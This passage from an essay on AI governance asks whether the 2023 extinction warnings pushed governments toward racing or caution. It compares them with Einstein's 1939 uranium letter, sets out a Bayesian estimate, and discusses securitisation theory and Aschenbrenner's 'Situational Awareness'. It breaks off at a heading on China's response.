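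### ChatGPT and the warnings came together

A minister who took an interest in AI in the spring of 2023 might have been responding to the warnings, to share prices or to a teenager using ChatGPT for homework. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In January 2023 Microsoft announced that it would invest billions more in OpenAI, in February Google announced a rival chatbot, and on 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, eight days before the date on the pause letter. On 30 May, the day the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement about extinction, the chip maker Nvidia was briefly worth a trillion dollars.

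The warnings were partly a reaction to the products. The pause letter, for example, asked AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4. So the products may have caused both the warnings and the government measures that followed. Such a shared cause, which statisticians call a confounder, can make two things occur together even if neither affects the other.

The record shows only the combined effect of ChatGPT and the warnings, so it can hide the warnings' own effect in either direction. Suppose ChatGPT alone would have made governments cautious, and the warnings then pushed them some way towards racing. The year would still have looked fairly cautious, even though the fear that warnings start a race was correct. Or suppose ChatGPT alone would have set off a scramble for national AI projects, and the warnings led governments to hold a summit instead. The year would have looked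 the same, but the warnings would deserve far more credit than Barnett gave them when he attributed the response mainly to the language models.

To separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT, we would need governments that had encountered only one of them. Before 2022, governments had the warnings but not ChatGPT. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk soon gave similar warnings in the newspapers. In October 2016 a White House committee concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. Those warnings produced neither a race nor restraint, probably because most officials thought the danger was decades away. This suggests that officials need to see a convincing product before they act on a warning. It doesn't show what they do once they are convinced, which is what worried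 people who feared a race.

It is even harder to find a government that saw ChatGPT but not the warnings, since the warnings were public. Britain's taskforce, whose remit changed in June 2023, comes closest to separating their effects, but it was only one small team.

### America was already competing

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Its final report came out in March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT. The commissioners were concerned about China, not extinction, and wrote that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. They wanted the government to double its spending on non-defence AI research every year, from $2 billion to $32 billion, a figure senators later used in their roadmap. They also wanted America to stay at least two generations ahead of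 China in chipmaking.

The chip export controls were based on the same reasoning. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, where previously it had aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. On 7 October, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. Officials said they wanted to hold back China's military and its surveillance of its own people.

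The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it was both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both tests, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. On 17 October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange test, which brought the A800 under the controls. This tightening came after the extinction warnings, and after Amodei had asked senators to secure the supply of chips. But it mostly closed a loophole in an existing policy, and officials gave the same military reasons as before.

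If Washington already wanted to beat China at AI, a warning could not have made it much more eager to. We would then see little change after the warnings whether or not the fear of starting a race was right, just as we learn little from a drug trial if the patients were already taking the drug.

This argument is persuasive about chips and research budgets, but less so about AGI. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, noted that the United States and China had both expressed long-term interest in AI (China had published a national plan in 2017), but mostly in uses well below human level. They saw little sign that either country feared the other would surprise it with AGI. Warnings in 2023 could therefore still have started a race to AGI, and the existing rivalry should have made that easier. A government that already distrusted its rival and already controlled the chips would be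 quicker than most to act on the news that AGI could decide the contest. The rivalry therefore makes 2023 a poor test of whether warnings lead governments to compete over AI in general, but a fairly strong test of whether they lead governments to rush for AGI.

### The uranium letter

The uranium case is the best evidence that eighteen months is too short. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and physicists soon saw that this might release enormous energy. In March 1939 George Pegram of Columbia University phoned the Navy and arranged for Enrico Fermi, a leading nuclear physicist, to talk to its officials, who asked him to keep them informed.

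Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, then helped Einstein write a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. Einstein wrote that a chain reaction in uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible. He believed that the German government was supporting such research and urged Roosevelt to do the same, according to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*. Alexander Sachs, an economist who informally advised Roosevelt, was to deliver the letter, but Germany invaded Poland and he did not meet Roosevelt until 11 October. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about the money. Sachs returned for breakfast the next day and persuaded him. Roosevelt told his military aide, "This requires action" (FDR Library's *Found in the Archives* (2011)).

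Roosevelt (1939), in *President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein*, wrote that he had convened a committee of the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the Army and Navy to "thoroughly investigate the possibilities". The committee met on 21 October and reported on 1 November that both atomic power and an atomic bomb were possible. It recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide for experiments.

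The sums that followed were tiny. In February 1940 the Army and Navy provided $6,000, or perhaps $140,000 in today's money, for materials. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of 1945, researchers had spent only about $3,200 of this by November. When the committee met again in April 1940, its members had heard that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium, but they still made no definite recommendations. They were ready to go ahead only on a small scale, "a step or two at a time", in the words of the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*.

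In June 1940 Roosevelt put the committee under a new body for military science led by Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had easy access to him. Bush's organisation signed its first uranium contract, for $40,000, on 8 November. By February 1941, eighteen months after the date on the letter, the government had a reorganised committee and a handful of small research contracts. Anyone checking then would probably have concluded that Einstein's warning had achieved nothing. Szilard and his friends had feared this in 1939, when Roosevelt took two months to see Sachs.

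### From a committee to an army project

Work on the bomb nearly stalled in 1941. In May, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences reported that a bomb was possible at some unknown date, but not before 1945. Gosling (2010) explains in *The Manhattan Project* that the report disappointed Bush, who needed evidence that uranium would matter in a war America might soon join. In July, Bush approved another $267,000 for the work.

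A British report, which Bush saw in draft in July 1941, changed his mind. In it, a group of scientists code-named the MAUD Committee calculated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily, would make an enormous explosion. They thought an ordinary aircraft could carry the bomb and that it might be ready in about two years. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* credits the British with helping the American effort to "turn the corner", because they had a specific plan and the President trusted its writers.

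James Conant, Bush's deputy, had wanted to put the uranium work aside until after the war. In September 1941 colleagues described a definite and highly effective weapon to him, and he told them, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first" (Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014)). On 9 October Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start making one. By November the government had approved sixteen uranium projects, for about $300,000 in total. Smyth compares this with the several million dollars budgeted for a single radar laboratory.

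Conant announced an "all-out" effort on 6 December 1941. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day, so the attack cannot explain the decision, though it helps explain how easily money came afterwards. Roosevelt approved a production plan in June 1942. Smyth records that the Army set up its Manhattan District on 13 August and put General Leslie Groves in charge in September. On 28 December Roosevelt approved the construction of full-scale plants, on the basis of a report that itemised $500 million of spending. The project eventually cost about $2.2 billion.

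The table's last column gives the date when the same amount of time had passed since the extinction statement of 30 May 2023.

| Date | Months since the letter | What the government had done | Equivalent date for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1939 | 3 | Set up a committee | August 2023 |
| February 1940 | 6 | Provided $6,000 | December 2023 |
| November 1940 | 15 | Signed a $40,000 contract | September 2024 |
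| February 1941 | 18 | A committee and small contracts | November 2024 |
| December 1941 | 28 | Announced an all-out effort | October 2025 |
| August 1942 | 36 | Set up the Army's Manhattan District | June 2026 |
| December 1942 | 41 | Approved full-scale plants | October 2026 |

According to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*, "no single decision" created the crash programme to build the atomic bomb, and the approval of December 1942 followed naturally from the tentative steps of 1939. If that is right, a committee can be the first stage of a crash programme, and an observer who classifies each measure separately will miss the connection. The Genesis Mission is the obvious candidate for such a first stage in AI.

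Secrecy was one sign that did appear early. American physicists tried to stop publishing on fission in the spring of 1939, and a year later they set up a system for holding papers back. Bush then blocked publication of uranium research and barred foreign-born scientists from his committee. The government was trying to keep uranium research secret well before it was willing to fund it. Nothing similar had happened in AI by late 2024. Britain's institute had grown out of a taskforce that recruited openly and published progress reports, and the governments at Bletchley had asked Bengio to summarise the science for everyone.

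### Where uranium is a poor guide

Einstein named a rival and asked the government to support a research programme. The signatories of 2023 asked for nearly the opposite: they wanted governments to slow AI down or treat it as a danger to everyone. If even a letter that asked for a race took three years to start one, a letter that asked for caution might take longer, or never start one.

The war also matters. Europe was at war before Roosevelt read the letter, and America had joined by the time he approved the plants. In 2023 the United States and China were rivals at peace, and their governments attended the same summit on AI safety.

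Much of the delay over uranium came from scientific uncertainty. Fermi thought in 1939 that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". As late as May 1941 the American panel had not worked out whether uranium-235 would explode in the way a bomb requires. An official who doubted AI in 2023 could try ChatGPT. That should have shortened the delay, which makes eighteen months without a crash programme more significant for AI than it was for uranium. But ChatGPT was not AGI, and an official could find it impressive and still have no idea how to get from it to AGI.

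Money is another difference. Adjusted for inflation, the British taskforce's first £100 million was nearly twenty times what the American government had approved for uranium by November 1941. Governments also responded much faster to AI than Roosevelt had to Einstein. Ministers found money within months and spent some of it on finding out what could go wrong, and most of what governments set up was for testing models. The slow start in 1939 is therefore only a partial defence of the people who feared a race.

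The most serious weakness of this view is that we remember Einstein's letter because a bomb followed, while most committees never grow into anything larger. Scientists in several countries knew about fission in 1939, and Gosling describes what became of their work. Germany occupied France, and Britain lacked the resources for a full programme of its own while it was fighting to survive. German officials never managed a coherent strategy, Japan ran short of materials, and the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949. Of these five countries and the United States, only the United States had a bomb by 1945. The uranium case shows that a small committee can grow into a crash programme, but not how often this happens.

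### Waiting for a roadmap

Levin and Maas suggest that such delays generally happen because a state will spend heavily on AGI only once scientists have divided the problem into smaller ones that engineers can work on at the same time. In 1932 America could have spent 40 per cent of its national income on the military uses of nuclear physics and would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because people didn't yet know what to spend the money on, as they did by 1942. Levin and Maas call the period in which money can buy rapid progress a "runway".

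Their theory predicts that governments will switch suddenly from cooperating to racing. Governments keep reassessing whether enough spending would get them to AGI quickly, and while they think it wouldn't, they lose little by cooperating. Once a government thinks it would, it assumes its rival can do the same and that it has to start first or risk losing. It may start too early. DARPA, the American military research agency, spent about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993 on what would now be called AGI and got nowhere near it.

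On this theory, governments stayed calm in 2023 only because officials did not yet see a roadmap to AGI. The warnings they received resembled Einstein's letter but lacked the detail of the MAUD report, which estimated how much uranium a bomb would need, how to build it and when it could be ready. Those who feared a race can therefore argue that the real test will come when a government believes somebody can tell it how to build AGI and roughly what that would cost.

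But the theory also removes much of the reason to blame the warnings. If governments start racing when they see a roadmap, they will do so whether or not anyone has told them about extinction. A warning could still speed up the race by making officials look for a roadmap sooner. Einstein's letter, for example, brought uranium to the attention of people who were ready to act when the British report arrived. But this effect is smaller than the one people feared when they decided not to warn governments.

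The paper also suggests that a sudden, large increase in funding for AI laboratories would show that the runway had begun. In 2020 no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year, and the paper concluded that the runway was probably still some way off. It estimated that a Manhattan-sized effort would cost about 0.4 per cent of American output at its peak, or some $80 billion a year, and judged this to be beyond private companies. In January 2025 Stargate's backers promised $500 billion over four years, an average of $125 billion a year. If they meant it, investors thought they could buy progress towards AGI. The American government still did not start its own project, perhaps because it had no need to.

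### How far belief should move

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Here the observation is that no government began a crash programme within eighteen months of the warnings. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Start with a 50 per cent belief that the fear is right. Suppose that a crash programme usually takes years to appear, so that even if the fear is right there is a 0.8 chance of seeing none in eighteen months. If the fear is wrong the chance is 0.97. It is not quite 1, because a government might start a crash programme for reasons unrelated to the warnings, as DARPA did with its smaller effort in 1983. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.82, and the new belief is

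(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.97) = 0.4 ÷ 0.885 ≈ 45 per cent.

In that case, the calm of 2023 and 2024 lowers the belief by five points. Now suppose a warned government would act quickly, so that if the fear is right, the chance of seeing no programme in eighteen months is only 0.3. With everything else unchanged, the calculation becomes 0.15 ÷ 0.635, or about 24 per cent, which is less than half the starting belief.

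The whole disagreement is over the chance of seeing no programme after eighteen months if the fear is correct, which depends mostly on how long a race should take to start. Suppose that, if the fear is correct, a programme is certain to come eventually and has the same chance of starting each month until it does. If the average delay is *T* months, the chance of seeing nothing after *t* months is e^(−*t*/*T*). A chance of 0.3 after eighteen months then implies an average delay of about 15 months, and a chance of 0.8 implies nearly seven years. If the average delay is three years, as it was from Einstein's letter to the Manhattan District, belief that the fear is correct falls to 38 per cent.

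| Average delay if the fear is right | Chance of no programme in 18 months | Belief after 18 months | Belief after 42 months, if there is still none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 0.30 | 24% | 6% |
| 3 years | 0.61 | 38% | 25% |
| Nearly 7 years | 0.80 | 45% | 39% |
| 20 years | 0.93 | 49% | 47% |

(The last column assumes that the chance of a programme starting for other reasons stays at 3 per cent for every eighteen months.)

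Someone can also arrive at 0.8 by thinking that warnings start a race quickly, but only some of the time. If one warning in five leads to a crash programme, always within a year, the chance of seeing none in eighteen months is 0.8. But in that case we would learn nothing more by waiting longer, and the belief would stay near 45 per cent.

Secrecy weakens the evidence further. Groves's project was secret, and outsiders know only that no government has announced a similar one for AGI. If one crash programme in three would stay hidden, the chance of seeing none from a quick-acting government rises from 0.3 to 0.53, and belief falls to 35 per cent instead of 24. Levin and Maas thought that a secret American or Chinese sprint would at least have set off persistent rumours because AI researchers work so openly, though they work less openly now than they did in 2020.

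The 0.97 is also too high if America might well have started a crash programme even without the warnings, because of ChatGPT or its older rivalry with China. Lowering it to 0.85 makes the result of the first calculation 48 per cent, which is barely informative.

Optimists can object that the calculation leaves out most of their evidence. Governments did more than refrain from a crash programme. Britain turned a capability team towards testing, and Biden made companies report dangerous results. If such steps were half as likely in a world where the fear is right as in one where it is wrong, the 45 per cent probability that it is right falls to 29. The commission's call for a Manhattan Project, eleven days short of eighteen months after the extinction statement, would push the probability back up. How far depends on whether the commission's members got the idea of AGI from the warnings, which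 they didn't say.

### The optimists ask for a deadline

Optimists have a good reply to the argument from delay. A fear with no time limit predicts nothing, because no period of calm could count against it. If any delay is allowed, the chance of seeing no programme in eighteen months is practically 1 if the fear is right, compared with 0.97 if it is wrong. This leads to the slightly absurd result that belief in the fear rises from 50 to 51 per cent because nothing happened.

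People who fear that warning governments starts a race should say how long after the warning they expect it to start, for reasons that do not depend on what governments went on to do. Someone who in early 2023 expected officials to rush into AGI within a year cannot, after seeing the Bletchley summit, change the estimate to seven years. It is hard to tell whether anyone has done this, because Karnofsky, Samin and the forum writer never gave a date. But their behaviour suggests that they did not expect a very long delay, because a race starting in 2040 would have been a weak reason to keep quiet in 2022, particularly for people who thought AGI might arrive sooner.

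Optimists who say that the fear of warnings starting a race was refuted by late 2024 also need a reason to think a frightened government would act within about a year. Roosevelt did not act that quickly, even with a world war under way and a letter suggesting that the German government was already supporting uranium research.

The history of the uranium project at least gives a deadline that nobody invented to suit the AI case. On the same timetable, an AGI project would have had an army office by June 2026 and money for full-scale construction by late October. Anyone who cites the slow response to Einstein's letter to discount the calm of 2023 should also accept those dates, or explain why a government would take longer over a technology that its companies were already selling.

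## The view that the wording of a warning decides the response

A fourth reading of the record is that the wording of a warning matters more than whether anyone warns governments at all. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt pointed to a rival, while the extinction statement of May 2023 described a danger to everyone. An official who hears that a rival may get AGI first will want to race, but one who hears that AGI threatens humanity may want to hold it back. If this reading is right, the people who kept quiet for fear of starting a race should have thought less about whether to warn governments and more about how to word the warning.

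Karnofsky's competition and caution frames are an informal version of this idea. International relations scholars have a more formal version, securitisation theory, which one of them applied to AI before ChatGPT came out.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They held that a danger becomes a security issue only when people present it as a threat to survival, so that measures that would normally be rejected become acceptable. Gideon Futerman, who has applied the theory to AI, gives the example of a coal plant near a border. If its air pollution kills ten people a year in the next country, nobody expects that country to bomb the plant, but if a missile from across the border kills five, bombing the launch site becomes a real possibility.

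*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) lists five parts of securitization: a speaker, something to protect (the "referent object"), a threat to its existence, an audience, and extraordinary measures. In the Covid pandemic, for example, health officials and ministers spoke, the population needed protection from a virus, legislatures and the public were the audience, and the measures included lockdowns. Securitization can succeed even when the danger is smaller than the speaker claims, as long as the audience is persuaded.

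The audience can also reject a warning's wording. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that people resist alarming accounts of a technology they use every day, because those accounts contradict their own experience. Nobody has experience of AGI, so a speaker who describes it as a threat to survival meets less resistance. By this argument, ChatGPT made AGI seem closer but in one respect made AI harder to present as a mortal danger, because millions of people were using it for homework.

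Extraordinary measures need not be aggressive. A crash programme to build AGI and a worldwide ban on building it would both qualify, because normal politics would be unlikely to produce either. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, describes securitization theory as partly an account of how a particular policy becomes possible. A speaker who wants a ban has to convince officials that AGI is a matter of survival, but that belief may lead them to build it instead.

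Buzan and Wæver added the idea of macrosecuritisation in 2009 for cases where the thing to protect is larger than a nation, such as a civilisation or humanity. They suspected that a nation lasts longer in that role, probably because it has a clear rival to define itself against.

### Sears on why great powers fail to protect humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, asked why states so often fail to take extraordinary action against dangers that threaten everyone. He defended his thesis at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), and died on 16 March 2023, six days before the date on the pause letter. He could not have fitted his theory to the 2023 warnings or the response to them, so those events are a fairer test of it.

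The memorial post *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023* reproduces the abstract of Sears's thesis. He studied three cases in detail: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–46), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–72), and AI from 2014 onwards. He looked more briefly at seven others, including the ozone hole and climate change. In each he traced a contest between two accounts of the danger. In the first, the great powers have to restrain themselves together to protect humanity. In the second, each nation has to protect itself from its rivals, usually by becoming stronger.

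Sears found that the great powers decide the outcome, because no world government exists to speak or act for humanity. If the humanity-wide account prevails among them, they may agree on extraordinary action. If the national account prevails, they put their own power first, and fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the common danger. He named three conditions that influence which account prevails: the stability of the balance of power, the strength and aims of the domestic groups behind each account, and leaders' beliefs about the threats.

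Atomic energy is the clearest failure. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have created an international authority to control it. Scientists had argued for something similar as a matter of human survival. But the Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb until the Americans gave up theirs, and each government came to see the other as the danger.

The successes are harder to interpret. In *Nathan Sears* (2023), Belfield, a colleague in the study of existential risk, reports that Sears counted nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter as dangers on which the great powers had reached agreement. Belfield doubted that the Biological Weapons Convention belonged on the list, because the Soviet Union cheated and launched the largest biological weapons programme ever. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that states first gave up their biological weapons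 for reasons of national security and negotiated the convention afterwards. If they are right, one of the theory's main successes began with the same focus on national security that, according to the theory, causes failure.

The theory also risks being circular. Sears defined macrosecuritisation failure as a warning about humanity's survival that does not produce a sufficient response from states, so such failures leave the danger in place by definition. When Futerman relied on this, a commenter objected that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition, and Futerman agreed that he had worded the point poorly. The claim worth testing is that the national account causes the failure. Sears had ten cases to test it with, and several involve the same nuclear weapons and the same two governments.

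Other scholars explain the failures by obstacles that a better-worded warning would do little to remove. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, consider that every attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has failed so far. They look for the reason in ideas about time, because talk of a threat to humanity's existence implies that humanity's time may run out. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that nuclear powers refuse to disarm partly because of "ontological security", a state's need for a stable sense of what it is.

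*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, builds on Sears to explain why nuclear weapons still exist. When scientists invented them, people disagreed about whether they threatened humanity. Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely recognised, armies and alliances depended on the bomb, and giving it up had become difficult. Nuclear deterrence also seems to make major wars rarer, but if it fails, the resulting war would be far worse. Each generation gets most of the benefit and leaves much of the risk to its successors.

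The article tentatively suggests that AI may follow the same path. A company or country might find each step profitable and only slightly dangerous, even if the steps together led to disaster. This is a reason to warn governments early, before the economy depends on the technology, but officials also find the warning hardest to believe then. The scientists of 1945 and 1946 framed their warning in terms of all humanity, as Sears would have recommended, but still failed.

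### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" is the best-known attempt to warn America about superintelligence in national terms. He published the essay in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, where he had worked on controlling systems more capable than people. He had also founded an AI investment firm.

Aschenbrenner began with the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which took four years. Developers were using more computing power each year and using it more efficiently. If those trends continued, he thought, models might be able to do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027. Companies could then run millions of copies, which might fit a decade of progress into a year or less and produce superintelligence. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. Since AI laboratories guarded their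 secrets badly, China could steal the crucial model just as this rapid progress began. He concluded that no start-up could handle superintelligence, and that the American government would end up running a project to build it.

He also recognized the danger from AI itself. He thought controlling superintelligence was an unsolved but solvable problem, and he wanted a lead over China partly to allow time to solve it. America could spend an extra six months on safety at the critical moment if its lead were one or two years, but not if it were one or two months. Amodei had made a similar argument to the Senate in 2023.

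He thought a treaty would be unstable because either side could gain so much by breaking it and racing ahead. He wrote that he believed in freedom and democracy because he did not know what the right values were and wanted different ones to flourish. He denied that he simply wanted American values to win.

There is little firm evidence about who read the essay in Washington. Ivanka Trump, the former president's daughter, recommended it online in September 2024. Futerman wrote that people connected to American politics had told him the essay's influence might be worse than he had feared, but that is hearsay. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Commission called for a Manhattan-style programme. The timing and content of that call are consistent with the essay having influenced it, but the commission's report does not show a link.

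### Futerman's critique

Futerman replied in July 2024 that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed to foresee. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". He found that "existential" appeared seven times but clearly referred to the danger AGI posed to everyone only once. Three of the other uses were about an "existential race" with China. In Sears's terms, Aschenbrenner had named the United States as the thing to protect and China as the threat.

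Word counts show emphasis better than reasoning, but Futerman also argued about what would follow. He doubted that America would ever use its lead to slow down for safety, because a government that had built the lead by treating AI as a matter of national survival would first have to stop thinking that way. The Manhattan Project carried on after the German bomb project had failed, and American politicians of the 1950s believed in a missile gap that did not exist. He also expected the security establishment to push safety researchers aside, as it had the scientists who wanted international control of atomic energy.

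His most worrying argument was that if superintelligence can defeat nuclear deterrence, a nuclear power that sees a rival close to building it has a reason to attack first. Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to understand what was at stake, so he could not also assume that China would do nothing while America built the project. Futerman drew a hopeful conclusion from the same premise. Two governments that both fear such a war, and cannot be sure of winning the race, may prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

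A commenter objected that Futerman treated the choice as one between stories when it was about incentives. The commenter argued that describing the danger as one to all humanity will not hold an agreement together if a country can win everything by breaking it. Futerman conceded that he had missed Aschenbrenner's paragraph on treaties, though he thought it contained little argument. He also replied that an unstable treaty would not by itself justify a national project, because governments can test models and set standards without treating AI as a matter of survival. This is a good reply, and it describes what governments did in 2023 rather well.

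### Twenty-five texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied how Americans in government, science and the press talked about the dangers of AI. They chose twenty-five texts, labelled passages with thirty codes such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

The study found two kinds of security language. Speakers who use threat language name an enemy, demand urgent action and justify exceptional measures such as secrecy. Speakers who use risk language describe conditions that could lead to harm and ask for precautions, monitoring and rules. The study treats both as distinct from ordinary politics, in which people weigh a problem against other priorities and reach compromises.

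In Biden's 2023 order, "risk" made up about 42 per cent of the codings, "regulation" 20 per cent and "militarization" less than 2 per cent. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which referred to China 696 times, "militarization" made up almost 11 per cent and "regulation" only 3 per cent. In a 2020 Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security, "militarization" made up 44 per cent.

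Here are five of the texts, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read them:

| Text | What needs protection | Main danger | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI | The United States | Rivals, above all China | Threat |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Humanity | AI | Threat |
| Biden's order, October 2023 | National security, among other things | Misuse and opaque systems | Risk |
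| Scientists' joint statements, 2023–24 | Humanity | Unsafe AI | Risk |
| "Situational Awareness", June 2024 | The United States and the "free world" | China and other rivals | Threat |

(The joint statements came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists.)

The extinction statement and Aschenbrenner's essay both use threat language but disagree about what needs protection. According to Sears's theory, that difference decides the response. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the framing of the threat and the measures chosen matter more. They prefer risk language because it makes cooperation easier and does not keep a country in a permanent emergency, though they admit risk language can make insecurity feel normal.

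The study's labels involve judgement. The extinction statement is 22 words long, uses "risk" or "risks" twice and never mentions a threat. The study classed it as threat language because it mentioned extinction, called for priority and compared AI to nuclear war. That is reasonable, but another reader could have classed it differently. Twenty-five texts are also too few to show how people in Washington talk in general, and the study measured how people spoke, not what their audiences did.

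### Whether wording was a cause or a symptom

The study contains evidence against the view that wording decides the response. The extinction statement spoke of a threat to humanity, but when Biden responded five months later, he spoke of risks involving national security, fraud and hiring. Officials had restated the warning in the terms they normally used.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that the language of a government text depended largely on which institution wrote it. Defence and security bodies wrote about adversaries, while civilian departments wrote about managing risk. They also noticed more threat language under Trump's first administration and more risk language under Biden, though they had too few documents to be sure. Listeners' roles and politics had a good deal to do with how they understood a warning, as when Blumenthal took Altman's to be about jobs.

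The warnings of 2023 mostly failed by the standards of securitisation theory, since a successful warning would have led to extraordinary measures, such as the moratorium that the pause letter requested. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a duty to report training and test results is ordinary politics, like the duties that drug and aircraft makers already have. It is therefore hard to credit the wording about a threat to all humanity with preventing a race. Neither account of the danger had prevailed, and officials fell back on testing and reporting, as governments often do with a new technology.

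The order of events also gives little support to the view that wording decides the response. The Guardian reported on 25 May 2023 that Downing Street had acknowledged an "existential" risk from AI for the first time, according to a note in *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023). The extinction statement, the year's best-known sentence about a risk to all humanity, came out five days later. Earlier warnings may have influenced Downing Street, but the statement did not introduce ministers to the idea.

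The conditions Sears identifies also support the view that the wording of the warnings reflected political conditions and did not decide the response. In 2023 China's rise was unsettling the balance of power, and American security agencies had strong reasons to care about it. Both conditions favoured treating AI as a national security issue, and Washington was already doing so through its chip controls. Biden and Sunak were willing to listen to scientists, which favoured treating AI as a threat to humanity. American policy changed after a new president with different beliefs took office in January 2025, and that change did not depend on rewording the warnings.

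The main evidence that wording matters comes from the atomic bomb. In 1939 Leo Szilard helped write a warning that named a rival, and the US government eventually built what he asked for. Near the end of the war he and other scientists began warning of a danger to everyone, and the government went on building bombs. The comparison is useful because the same man warned the same government about the same technology. But by the second warning the bomb existed, the war was ending, and the Soviet Union was becoming the new rival, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of his wording.

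Wording probably helps to decide which officials take up a warning, even if it doesn't decide what they do. A warning about a rival's weapons is more likely to go to a defence ministry than to a standards agency. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, reaches the compatible conclusion that securitisation theory explains why AI reached the security agenda, but explains much less about how different systems of government then turn the threat into policy.

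Hobson and Corry doubt that any speaker can keep humanity at the centre of a security warning. The idea of security that Sears borrowed developed around nation states, with enemies, emergencies and a sovereign who decides what the emergency requires. Hobson and Corry warn that people who apply it to the whole planet may keep thinking in those terms, and that a powerful state may pursue its own interests in humanity's name. Aschenbrenner's essay shows how easily this could happen. He wrote of a duty to the free world and to all of humanity, and thought the way to fulfil it was for America to win.

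### Talking to the officials with power

National-security officials may be the only audience able to prevent a disaster, even if they are also the one most likely to start a race. They control intelligence, export controls and much of the money, and politicians who dismiss AI safety may still listen to them. A commenter on Futerman's critique made this case in July 2024, arguing that political opposition to sensible action looked overwhelming, that Vance seemed to regard AI safety as a left-wing cause, and that security officials might have enough influence with Republicans to change that. The commenter wanted to talk to those officials without necessarily asking for a Manhattan Project, but expected that talking to them would "more or less inevitably lead to the latter".

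That is an unusually frank statement of the fear that warning governments starts a race, and it comes from someone who favoured warning them anyway. Samin had also expected intelligence agencies to pay more attention to capabilities than to danger. *High vs. Low AGI* raises a further concern about what happens after the first conversation. Security agencies can classify information and restrict who takes part in a programme, so they can control how everyone else hears about the threat, and the person who gave the warning may not be present when officials decide what it means.

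Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are more hopeful about working through national security. A government that fears AI-designed pathogens may make its companies build in safeguards, which would protect people in other countries too. Making companies guard their models against Chinese theft would also make the models harder for terrorists to get. National measures could be a first step towards an international agreement, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think happened with biological weapons. But they expect the opposite result if officials care more about beating a rival to transformative AI than about the dangers of AI. In the extreme case, a country might attack another's data centres to stop it from winning.

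By 2025, some people who had described AI as a danger to all humanity were trying to reach people focused on national security. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former chair of the National Security Commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang, an AI executive. The paper treats loss of control as a national security problem, alongside terrorism and competition between states. It proposes that rivals deter each other from making a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any such project. It also recommends limiting the spread of dangerous AI and strengthening American competitiveness. The paper presented loss of control in a way that could reach readers concerned about China, but it also gave them more reasons for that concern.

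*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds national-security arguments throughout the major AI companies' submissions on Trump's Action Plan. Anthropic asked for stronger security measures, while Amazon said that open markets and policies that favour "technological dynamism" best served American security. The paper argues that once officials equate leadership in AI with national security, they have an almost irresistible argument against regulation, because any rule looks like a threat to the country's survival. Presenting extinction risk to security officials as a national problem may get their attention, but people who do so will have to compete with companies that use the same language to ask for fewer rules.

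## How China responded

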